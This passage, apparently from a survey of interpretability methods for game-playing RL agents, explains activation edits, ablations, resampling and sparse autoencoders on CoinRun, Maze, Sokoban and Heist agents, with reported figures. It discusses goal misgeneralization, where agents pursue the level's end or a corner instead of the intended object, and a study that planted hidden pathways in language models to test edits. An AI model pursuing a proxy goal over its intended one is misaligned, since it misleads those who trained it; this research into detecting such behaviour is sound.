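|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the wall | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Coin removed | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Coin swapped for a buzzsaw | 0 | 6 | 6 |
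| Wall removed, coin kept | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Coin added far from any wall | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Moving the coin tests whether units respond to its location. As the coin moves across the screen, activity should pass from one unit of the channel to the next, and the coin should stop affecting a unit once it leaves that unit's receptive field. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese in a similar way to identify channel 55 of the Maze agent, and researchers have also swapped objects in Heist.

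Some edited screens will be unlike those in normal play even though the game drew them, such as a screen showing the end of a level with the coin missing. To find these, the researcher can compare activations across the whole layer with their usual range in play, and report separately any pairs of original and edited screens in which many channels fall outside that range. An edit can also change more than intended, such as when a moved coin covers a platform edge, so it helps to test the coin in several places.

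If an agent has memory, both screens of a pair should start from the same stored activations. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the effect of the coin with the effect of different histories. The shared activations may still contain information about the coin from earlier frames. Replaying the last several moves without the coin avoids this, as long as the agent is made to repeat the same moves in both versions.

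## Altering activations to test what a channel tells the agent

Editing the screen shows what makes a unit respond, but the agent may not use that response. To test whether it does, a researcher can leave the screen unchanged, alter a channel's activations, and let the later layers run as usual. If the agent then picks a different move, the later layers must depend on that channel. The result doesn't show which pixels activate the channel, because the edit replaces whatever the pixels produced. In CoinRun, for example, a channel that responds to the end wall could steer the agent just as strongly as one that responds to the coin.

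| Edit | What the researcher does | What a change in behaviour shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets the whole channel to zero or to its average | Later layers depend on the channel in some way |
| Weight projection | Changes the next layer's weights so that they ignore one combination of channels | Later layers depend on that combination |
| Resampling | Replaces the channel with its activations from another game image | Later layers depend on something that differs between the two images |
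| Single-cell edit | Sets one unit to a chosen value | Later layers respond to activity at that position |

Ablation and projection only remove information. Nearly any damage to a network makes it play worse, so the researcher has to check which abilities get worse. Resampling and single-cell edits supply false information, which allows a more specific prediction. For example, if a channel marks the cheese's location for the Maze agent, moving the mark should make the agent head toward the new location.

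### Blinding the CoinRun agent to one object

The CoinRun developers had used attributions to find combinations of channels in layer 2b that seemed to detect buzzsaws and enemies moving left. To test these labels, they edited the next convolution's weights so that it could no longer use one of the combinations. If the vector *v* lists how much of each of the 32 channels the combination contains, the matrix

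$$P = I-\frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes the part of the activations that lies along *v* and keeps the rest. The next convolution has a 32×32 table of weights for each of its 25 filter positions, and the developers multiplied every table by *P*.

In the invented two-channel example from the discussion of NMF, the coin factor is *v* = (2, 1). The projection turns the coin's activations (4, 2) into (0, 0), as intended, but it also turns the wall's activations (0, 3) into (−1.2, 2.4), because the wall shares a channel with the coin. The CoinRun edits largely avoided this side effect because each combination was almost a single channel, so the projection did little more than delete that channel's weights.

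The developers then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw combination removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy combination removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
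| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw combination made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common, while the rates of other failures barely changed. General damage to the agent would have made all failures more common. The edit for left-moving enemies also increased failures from right-moving ones, probably because enemies can turn around after the agent has failed to detect them.

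The last row shows how often an agent fails when it cannot detect buzzsaws at all. The edit caused only 39% of the extra failures that a complete inability to detect them would cause. The developers briefly tried repeating the procedure but couldn't get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The agent must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. One candidate is the channel behind the factor labelled "buzzsaw or platform". If the agent also needs that channel to land on platforms, removing it would cause other kinds of failure.

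### Resampling the Maze agent's cheese channels

Mini and colleagues found their cheese channels by moving the cheese around a maze and looking through the 128 channels of one layer. They selected, by eye, eleven channels whose activity followed the cheese. The first they noticed was channel 55, which had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. Zeroing it in dozens of mazes made the agent slightly but reliably less likely to head for the cheese, and the team noticed no other effect.

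They then tested whether the eleven channels carry only the cheese's location. While the network processed one maze, they replaced these channels' activations with those it had computed for another maze with different walls. If the hypothesis is right, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

Mini and colleagues measured the effect at the decision square, the fork where the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely action in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the first figure could still be well below 100%, because the new location may lie in the same direction as the old one, or the agent may have been heading for the corner anyway. But the second figure would be zero, so the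 channels evidently carry some other information that affects the agent's choice.

In a second test, the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and repeated the swap with eleven other randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

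Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese channels, which supports their label. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing these channels' activations had a larger effect than replacing those of other channels, which would be unexpected if the cheese channels carried only the cheese's location. The authors found these results somewhat weaker than they expected. They suspect they had picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the agent. The average may also hide large effects at a few forks because changes elsewhere are tiny, and one reader of the original write-up suggested weighting each square by how often the agent visits it. The control with random channels applies only to this average, not to the 40% and 11% figures at decision squares.

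### Redirecting the agent with one activation

In the single-cell test, Mini and colleagues set one unit of channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked most reliably for targets in the upper right, and it could not steer the agent to some places.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, chose each open square in turn as the target, and calculated how likely the agent was to take the shortest path there:

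$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t\mid\pi)=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here *π*(*a<sub>i</sub>* | *s<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability of the correct move at step *i*, and *t* is the number of steps. The *t*-th root gives an average per step, so long paths don't score low merely because they are long. On 13×13 mazes, the score averaged over all target squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one unit in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

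These figures are not success rates. If the agent made the correct move with probability 0.647 at each of ten steps, it would complete the path without a mistake only 1.3% of the time, although it could still arrive after some wrong moves. A path with nine near-certain steps and one fork where the agent takes the correct turn 1% of the time also scores about 0.63. The average also includes squares the agent would probably have reached without any edit. Editing seven of the more effective channels together gave a score of about 0.9 for targets on the agent's usual route to the corner and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from it, though the edit raised the average score at every distance.

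Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking mechanisms besides the eleven channels. That is likely, but the gap could also arise because the edits imitate the effect of real cheese poorly. Real cheese produces a pattern over several neighbouring units, with a different strength in each channel, and a single value in one cell doesn't reproduce it. Copying the eleven channels' activations from a run with real cheese on the target square would help distinguish between these explanations.

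The single-cell edits also showed that channels with similar activation maps can affect the agent differently. Channels 42, 55 and 88 all track the cheese. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 influenced the agent only in certain parts of the maze.

The negative values in channel 55 seem to matter little. They can't affect the convolutions in the next residual block, because the block first sets negative values to zero, but they can bypass those convolutions through the skip connection. When the team replaced every value in the channel except the edited cell's with a negative constant, the edit still redirected the agent about as well. The agent was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the constant had overwritten the positive values at the cheese's location.

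Across 100 mazes, the agent was much less likely to choose the path to the cheese after the edit described earlier, which subtracts the difference that the cheese makes to the whole layer's activations. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made its behaviour incoherent, so the effect didn't come only from disturbing the activations. In some mazes the subtraction had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but in others the agent behaved differently from how it did when the cheese was hidden. Adding the difference instead of subtracting it had almost no effect, perhaps because the agent had already detected the cheese and didn't respond to a stronger signal.

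### A goal or a location

Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as representations of a goal. In a comment on the original write-up, a reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. A co-author replied that "motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network's calculation that draws the agent towards a target. A channel that supplies the target's location belongs to that calculation. In another reply, the team said that the cheese channels seem to draw the agent towards the cheese under slightly different conditions, so they are not just duplicates of one another.

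The reader accepted that changing the location redirects this agent, but doubted that such edits would give reliable control over a more capable agent with complicated plans. The author agreed and said control wasn't the main purpose of the work.

This dispute is partly about words and partly about how the network works. An agent could have one component that stores the cheese's location and another that decides whether to go there. The single-cell edit would redirect such an agent just as well, so its success doesn't favour either side. Its failures are more informative, because the agent still ignored some targets with channel 55 set to the same +5.5, much as it ignores real cheese in some mazes. Something other than the strength of that signal must therefore help decide whether the agent pursues the target, which fits a location channel better than a complete goal. A further test would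 be to compare the channel's activity at the cheese in mazes where the agent goes to it and mazes where it doesn't. A pure location signal should be about equally strong in both.

### A channel that sends the agent up

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) describes channels in the same agent's last convolutional layer that represent directions rather than places. The author compared pairs of mazes that differed by one wall, which changed the direction in which the path to the cheese started. Channel 121's total activity was above 35 when the path led up and below 11 otherwise. This activity appeared only near the mouse, wherever the cheese was, so the channel's activation map would be a poor guide to the cheese's location.

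The author then selected mazes in which this total exceeded 30 at the decision square. When the cheese was in the top right area used in training, the agent went up and the cheese was in that direction in 99.5% of the mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up in 95% of the mazes, but the path to the cheese led up in only 39%.

If high activity in channel 121 makes the agent go up, setting the channel to zero should help when the cheese is at the bottom. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, this edit raised how often the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The agent succeeded in 157 mazes where it had previously failed, and failed in 35 where it had succeeded. An improvement is stronger evidence than a decline, since arbitrary damage rarely helps an agent. However, the author didn't repeat the test with an unrelated channel. Any edit that made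 the agent less likely to head for the top right might also have led it to the cheese more often.

### Clearing the Sokoban agent's memory

The Sokoban agent's channels carry values from one move to the next, so an ordinary ablation would remove both what a channel has stored and what it computes from the current screen. To remove only the stored values, Taufeeque and colleagues set them to zero before each move, then let the network recalculate the channel from the new screen and the unaltered channels. This also kept the activations closer to those that occurred in training.

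They compared the 59 channels that they had labelled as carrying planned paths with the other 37.

| Channels cleared before each move | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |

The last row allows a comparison between equal numbers of channels, since clearing 59 should do more damage than clearing 37. In that comparison, clearing path channels still did about four times as much harm. The agent therefore relies on these channels to carry information from one move to the next.

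The agent may still need a channel even if clearing its old values causes only a small drop. The 37 other channels include the eight that carry the agent's next move. The network calculates that move afresh each time, so clearing the old values in these eight channels has little effect. Changing their new values, however, almost always changes the move.

Taufeeque and colleagues measured this second kind of influence across 10,000 moves. They edited activations according to each channel's label to try to change the agent's chosen action, and counted how often this worked. They compared these edits with edits based on the earlier probes.

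| What they edited | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, active at every square | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, active at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The next-action channels score highest partly because they are close to the output. They contain the agent's decision, so changing them is almost the same as changing the move directly, and a researcher learns little from it about how the agent plans. The box-movement channels are more informative because they act earlier. The agent-movement channels score lower because they affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was pushing one.

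The authors base their criticism of the probes partly on these scores. The gap between channels and probe is large for agent movement, but for box movement it is under four percentage points, and each score has an error margin of more than two points. The box-movement comparison is therefore only weak evidence against probes.

Path channels often have negative values where a planned path runs into a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that these values travel back along the path and erase it. To test this, they made the negative values near a wall positive in one level, and the agent planned a route straight through the wall. When they repeated the edit at suitable moments in 512 levels, it stopped the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. Negative values in short-term channels also suppress competing plans, which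 may explain the lower figure.

They also wrote two unfinished paths into the agent's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both paths were two squares short of the target, the agent took the longer one. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter path was two squares short, it took the shorter one. The agent seems to favour the plan that connects first and most strongly, which is usually but not always the shortest. This test used a single hand-built level.

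An ablation can also target the connection between two channels instead of a whole channel. Normally, a plan to push a box down suppresses an equally good plan to push it right. After the team zeroed the weights connecting those channels, both plans stayed active. Zeroing either channel would have removed one of the plans, so it could not have revealed this suppression. The team found similar channels and connections in four more networks, but reported these causal tests only for the original network.

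### When other channels fill the gap

If several channels carry the same information, removing one may have no effect. Suppose two coin channels have activations *a* and *b*, and the value output depends on min(1, *a* + *b*). If both activations are 1, this minimum is 1. Removing both channels lowers it to 0, but removing either one leaves it at 1, so a researcher who tested the channels one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

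The game agents have many such overlaps, including the Maze agent's cheese channels and the Sokoban agent's box-movement channels. *Localizing goal misgeneralization* also reports that, in one maze, zeroing 16 apparently important channels in the Maze agent's last convolutional layer changed its action probabilities considerably, but the agent would still have gone to the cheese. It is therefore only weak evidence that a channel has no use if ablating it doesn't change what the agent does. If the ablation does change what the agent does, that is good evidence that other channels can't fully replace the ablated one.

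Removing channels in groups helps, as long as the researcher also removes random groups of the same size for comparison. The choice of outcome measure matters too. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) describes a maze agent whose convolutions the researchers broke down into ranked components. When they kept only the strongest component for each output channel in every convolutional layer, the agent still solved its mazes but made some wrong moves. This damage showed in the number of steps the agent took, but would not have shown in the share of mazes solved.

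### Values the later layers have never received

For some channels, zero is far outside the normal range. Channel 7 in the Maze agent's last convolutional layer normally has values between about 20 and 55. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, 20 − *a*) from such a channel's activation *a*. In ordinary play, this unit always outputs zero. Setting the channel to zero raises the unit's output to 20, a strong signal that the agent has never used. The researcher might attribute the resulting change in behaviour to the loss of the channel, when the new signal caused it. Replacing the channel with its average, or with activations from another game image, avoids this particular problem.

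Individually normal values can form an abnormal combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the normal pairs of activations fill a circle of radius *r* around (0, 0), then (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both normal. Taking the first number from one pair and the second from the other gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They show that the same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Resampling a few channels therefore doesn't guarantee realistic activations, because the remaining channels still come from the original image.

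Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use. The single-cell edit risks the second kind because channel 55 marks one place as the cheese while the other ten cheese channels mark another place or none, which would hardly ever happen in an ordinary maze. The eleven-channel edit is somewhat reassuring, since it made the channels mark the same place and redirected the agent more strongly with smaller values. Resampling, which used real activations, also changed where the agent went, but when the activations came from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually headed for the top right instead.

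### Edits tuned on the test case

Mini and colleagues chose the value of +5.5 by trying different strengths on one maze. That maze was among the 100 they used to measure how well the edits worked, but a single maze can't have changed the average much. A greater concern is that they adjusted the strengths of both the one-channel and the eleven-channel edits to redirect the agent as well as possible. With enough adjustment, a channel that normally has little to do with the cheese might also redirect the agent. A fair control would be to tune an edit to randomly chosen channels in the same way, then test all the edits on new mazes.

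Tuning the edits automatically makes the problem worse. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. On every test sentence, these pathways stayed inactive unless an edit activated them. The researchers then trained edits to change the models' choice of pronoun. When the pathways produced visibly unusual activity in later units, 81–100% of the successful edits got most of their effect through the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed signs of working in a similar way. But in an unmodified Qwen model, on a different grammar task, about 30% of the successful edits of one restricted type depended on unusual activity in later layers.

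Liu and Chen also found that they could not reliably tell which edits had worked through a hidden pathway by measuring how far the edited activations were from normal ones. In a better test, they kept every later unit within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This test is less reliable when each unit is within its normal range but the combination of units is unusual. A researcher could apply it to the Maze agent by recording the later units' ranges in mazes where the agent makes the same move without an edit. If the single-cell edit still redirected the agent with those units kept within their ranges, the edit would be more likely to work through the pathways that real cheese activates.

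## Why a channel and an object may fail to correspond

A researcher can use all of these methods correctly and still find no channel that matches the coin. An agent trained on too few levels may not have learned a general coin detector because it could succeed without one. A channel that detects coins may also respond to similar shapes, or to the wall usually beside them. Several objects may share the same channels, and some channels represent things that aren't objects, such as the direction of the next move.

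### Agents trained on too few levels

The CoinRun developers found clear object channels in only one of their agent's five convolutional layers, layer 2b. They noticed that objects are also what varies most in the game. CoinRun generates a new layout for every level but draws it from a few fixed pictures, and its rules never change. The earlier layers seemed to have memorised the colour patterns that distinguish those pictures, and the later layers contained mixtures of objects that the developers couldn't decipher.

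From this they formed the *diversity hypothesis*: at a given level of abstraction, such as pixel patterns, objects or rules of play, a network tends to develop interpretable features if and only if its training data are diverse enough at that level. They expect the "only if" part to hold because an agent trained on few game levels can memorise them without developing features that work elsewhere. Features that work only in those levels are hard for people to interpret. The developers are less confident in the "if" part, because a feature also has to be useful for the task.

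To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents for each number, and extracted eight features from each agent. Two researchers, who were not shown the number of levels, then rated whether each feature consistently marked the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable, average | Lowest and highest of the four ratings |
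|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4%, 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6%, 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70%, 96% |

Every agent completed over 99% of its own training levels, so only new levels showed how much the agents had memorised. In one agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly from the start of a level to the end. The agent had apparently memorised how many steps remained, and its features responded to irrelevant shapes in the background.

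The average rating rises steeply between 1,000 and 30,000 levels, by far more than the raters' disagreements could explain. Below 1,000 levels there is no such trend, although the agents get better at new levels. The 20% for agents with 100 levels also depends heavily on one rating of 53%, given to an agent that the other researcher rated 9%.

The developers acknowledged that raters could partly guess the number of levels from how smoothly the value rose, and that they may have exaggerated the trend by no longer collecting ratings once it seemed clear. They called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

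The rating criteria also penalize clear features that have no bearing on the reward. A feature that reliably marked one background shape, for example, would score badly even though it would be easy to see what it responded to. The ratings therefore partly measure whether an agent relies on sensible cues, which is close to measuring how well it copes with new levels. Some channels in the agents trained on few levels may have responded clearly to parts of the screen that were irrelevant to the reward.

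The network's architecture also affects how well channels correspond to objects. Of the developers' changes to the original network, reducing the number of convolutional layers seemed to help most. It concentrated the object features in one layer, whereas a deeper network would have spread them over several layers and mixed them with less interpretable features.

Later evidence comes from other kinds of network. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* describes very small artificial networks that stored individual data points when they had little training data and general features when they had more. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models. Retraining only the final layer on diverse data, with the internal features fixed, showed that training on uniform data had damaged those features. Good features also deteriorated when training continued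 on uniform data. Both results support the idea that narrow training produces less general features, but neither study tested whether people could interpret those features.

### Shapes mistaken for objects

Diverse training doesn't prevent every mistake. The CoinRun developers looked for errors in their fully trained agent using *generalized advantage estimation*, a calculation from training that measures how much better or worse things turned out after each action than the value had predicted:

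$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Here *V<sub>t</sub>* is the value at step *t*, *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward, *γ* = 0.999 and *λ* = 0.95. If the value is correct except for one frame, where it is 3 percentage points too high, *A* is −0.03 for that frame. For the frame before it, the rise in value and the fall that follows almost cancel, so *A* is only 0.0015. Sorting frames by *A* therefore finds the frame with the error.

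In one frame, the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin, and the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. In another, it misidentified the crouching player as a buzzsaw, and the value fell from 94% to 85%. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but it contributed less to the drop. Both errors were too brief to change how the agent played.

These cases fit the developers' view that the agent recognises objects by a few pixels in the right arrangement. A channel's example patches would be unlikely to reveal such errors, because they show the strongest activations, which are likely to come from the thousands of real coins rather than from one odd piece of background. The two cases don't show how often false detections happen, and the search finds only those that change the value.

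Langosco and colleagues found a more systematic confusion in an agent they had trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to get there. Every line in training was yellow, so training frames could not be used to tell whether a channel in this agent responded to lines or to yellow. The team measured only the agent's behaviour, but "yellow" would be a safer label than "line" for any channel that guided it.

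### A coin that always stands beside a wall

The background shape mistaken for a coin lay next to a wall, as real coins do in ordinary levels. The network may have learned to treat the wall as part of the evidence for a coin. When Langosco's team moved the coins, both their own agent and the developers' published agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, even though attribution maps from ordinary levels had shown coins raising the published agent's value estimate.

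The team then applied the developers' tools to levels with moved coins, where the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. In ordinary levels, one factor had example patches that clearly showed coins. In the altered levels, several factors had coins in their patches, some along with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. The team considered this inconclusive. They got a clearer result by tracking the agent's value estimate through one run. It rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall than when a coin was in view.

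One of the CoinRun developers agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but pointed out several weaknesses in the analysis of its features. The agent was trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the grey squares that show the player's speed. The altered levels therefore differed from the training levels in more than the coin's position. The missing squares could affect the coin factor in particular, because it also responds to the speed they show.

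The team had also used the altered levels both to find the factors and to calculate the attributions. NMF keeps only the few factors that account for most of the attribution, so if the coin's attribution had merely weakened, the coin factor could have dropped out of the summary while the network still had its coin channel. To avoid this, the developer suggested finding the factors in ordinary levels and keeping them fixed when calculating attributions in the altered ones.

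A weaker attribution would itself have two possible causes. An attribution is roughly the channel's activation multiplied by how sensitive the value is to it, so either could have fallen. These invented numbers give the same attribution for both:

| Situation | Activation at the coin | Sensitivity of the value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level | 6 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Moved coin, weaker detection | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
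| Moved coin, less effect on the value | 6 | 0.0017 | 0.01 |

The developer expected a mixture of the two. Recording the activations separately would show whether this is correct. Lower sensitivity is plausible because the dense layers have separate weights for each grid position. In ordinary levels, coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so training never adjusted those weights for coins there.

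Coins appear in the patches of several factors, but this doesn't mean that the network has several coin detectors. Similarly, the top patches of the "buzzsaw or platform" factor contained buzzsaws, but the factor didn't respond only to buzzsaws.

The coin has some effect on the agent's policy, although it made no discernible difference to the value. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, which it could collect only by accident. Agents trained only with coins at the end of the level missed visible coins less often than that. When the team placed coins at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at collecting them. Comparing the channels of such an agent with those of the original would show whether a few exceptions are enough for the network to represent the coin and the wall separately.

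### An object without a channel of its own

Information about an object can also be spread over many channels, none of which marks it on its own. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found this in the first layer of the Maze agent. Its activation maps showed walls, paths and corners, but no map stood out at the mouse or the cheese, even though their pixels are the most distinctive on the screen.

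They then analyzed all 64 channels together by treating each grid position as a point with 64 coordinates, one per channel, and grouping nearby points into clusters. The points for positions around the mouse and the cheese lay far from the points for walls and corners. The first layer therefore preserves the difference between cheese and floor, but a researcher who examined the channels one at a time would conclude that it does not represent the cheese.

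Clustering worked less well deeper in the network. In the layer where Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese, one automatic method put most positions into one cluster and many of the others each into a separate cluster. The activation maps also became harder to read. In the network's second stage, several maps peaked just below the mouse instead of on it, which could be a spatial offset or an effect of the coarser grid. The team worked from a few mazes and judged the maps by eye.

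### Four objects in the same channels

The Heist study found a different kind of sharing. The agent has to collect the blue, green and red keys in that order before it can reach the gem. The University of Cape Town thesis investigated how the agent selects its next target. Even in mazes without locks, where it could go straight to the gem, the agent went for the blue key first about 93% of the time.

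The author built a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm and let the agent walk through it once. At each step, the author put each key and the gem in that place in turn and recorded the activations for all four screens. The same channels were active whichever object was there, but their average activation differed. During the walk, the four averages rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in layer 3a and 0.931 in layer 4a, the last two convolutional layers. The author concluded that the level of activation, not which channels are active, identifies the object.

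These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. If a channel with 64 units responds only to the blue key, an activation of 6.4 at the key's location raises the channel's average by 0.1. The walls and the mouse also contribute to the average, and they are the same in all four versions.

| Object in the arm | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue key | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
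| Green key, red key or gem | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The two rows have a correlation of 1, even though this channel detects the blue key perfectly. Correlation is unaffected by constant differences, so it can't distinguish a channel shared by four objects from one dedicated to a single object. Comparing the activations at the object's location would be more informative.

### Channels that mark places still to visit

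The author also followed the channels through whole levels. The averages of several channels jumped each time the agent collected an object. In channel 18 of layer 4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a level to −0.8 near the end. Values were strongly negative over the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and the values around an object rose to nearly zero once the agent collected it. The author calls this *spatial gating*.

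In one test, the author put one object in each arm of a cross-shaped maze and set the activations in three arms to zero. The walls didn't change, so the agent could still go anywhere, but it went to the remaining arm in every trial. It avoided the edited arms whichever objects they held. The author then removed channels from the edit one at a time and found that zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent away from any arm. Leaving out one of these 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

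This result is good evidence that positions in the grid correspond to places in the maze and that the agent uses them to navigate. It is weaker evidence that the negative values in particular matter, because the edit erased positive values too. If a key produced a positive activation in one of these channels, the edit would have hidden the key from the agent. Setting only the negative values to zero would distinguish between the two explanations.

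The paper describes the negative values as suppressing future goals until their turn comes. If so, removing them from an arm should make the agent more likely to go there, but it made the agent less likely to. The result fits better with the simpler description that negative values mark places still to visit, since an arm's values would be zero after the agent had cleared it.

### Redirecting the agent with a constant

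If the channel averages rise as the agent progresses through a level, adding a constant to a layer might make the agent behave as though it were further along. The author added the same number to every unit in one layer and recorded which object the agent collected first in the cross-shaped maze. The table gives some of the strongest effects.

| Layer | Number added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4a | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
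| 4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| 4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| 2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| 2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |
| 1a | Most effective value | Gem, 50% |

The agent mostly continued to navigate well, although with extreme values it more often collected nothing. Other edits worked much less well, including the Maze study's method of adding or subtracting the difference an object makes to the activations.

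Spatial gating can explain the green key, since a layer with fewer strongly negative values resembles one from a level where the blue key is already gone. It doesn't explain why subtracting a constant in layer 4a leads to the red key, or why the red key requires a positive number in layer 2a. The author suggests that the signal may wrap around somehow, and says it is hard to predict which number leads to which object. The percentages are the best results from a sweep over many values, so they may be slightly too high. Because the edit changes every channel equally, it can't show what any single channel represents.

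### What the Heist probes could read

The author trained linear probes on each layer to predict which object the agent should collect next and in which direction it should move.

| Layer | Next object | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1a (convolutional) | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| 2a (convolutional) | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| 3a (convolutional) | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| 4a (convolutional) | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| First dense layer | 87.5% | 62.9% |
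| Second dense layer | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Third dense layer | 20.4% | 21.1% |

In the author's interpretation, the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers turn it into a movement. The fall in the first column fits this, but the second column hardly does, since the best dense layer is less than four percentage points above layer 3a. The author attributes the near-random result for the third dense layer to the network compressing everything into action probabilities and a value. But the agent chooses its moves from those probabilities, so the direction must still be present. The probes evidently missed information in that layer, and may have missed some in others.

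A high probe score for the next object doesn't show that a layer represents a target. The next object is always the first one left in the order blue, green, red, gem, so a probe that detected which objects were still on the screen could also predict it. How strongly a channel activates is ambiguous in the same way. In most training levels, the type of target and the stage of the game go together, much like the coin and the wall in CoinRun, so a channel that tracks progress would also seem to encode the target's identity.

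Layer 1a contains single-object detectors, which the later layers seem to lack. Five of its channels each identified blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five others did so for red keys, and three for the gem. The keys have different colours, so a simple colour filter might be enough to detect them. The 20% figure for the whole layer may measure something different, because a linear probe with access to every channel should do at least as well as one limited to the best channel. The agent appears to detect at least some of the objects separately at first and to combine them in later layers.

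### What the sparse autoencoders can rule out

A channel that responds to several objects may be *polysemantic*, meaning that it represents several features at once. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so must overlap them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that this happens in certain small artificial networks. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition, a property of the whole representation, is distinct from polysemanticity, a property of single units.

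Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely to separate overlapping features in language models, and have since tried them on game-playing agents. DuPlessie, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, asked what changes they need for this purpose, using a simple artificial environment. The Heist author trained five autoencoders for each of layers 3a and 4a. At every position on the grid, an autoencoder takes the activations *a* of the 32 channels, computes 128 features *f*, and reconstructs the activations from them:

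$$f=\max(0,\;Wa+b),\qquad \hat a=Df+c,\qquad \min\;\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The last term penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at once. The weights are the same at every position, which preserves the layout of the grid. The reconstructions were almost perfect. Running on them, the agent reached 102% of its original performance with layer 3a and 99.6% with layer 4a.

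If the network had separate representations of the keys that only overlapped in its channels, the autoencoder should have found a feature for each key. The author tested this by setting one feature at a time to a chosen value at one location in a maze with all four objects. The same feature could draw the agent towards different objects at different values, just as the original channels could. The author took this to confirm that the network shares its channels and that polysemanticity isn't the explanation.

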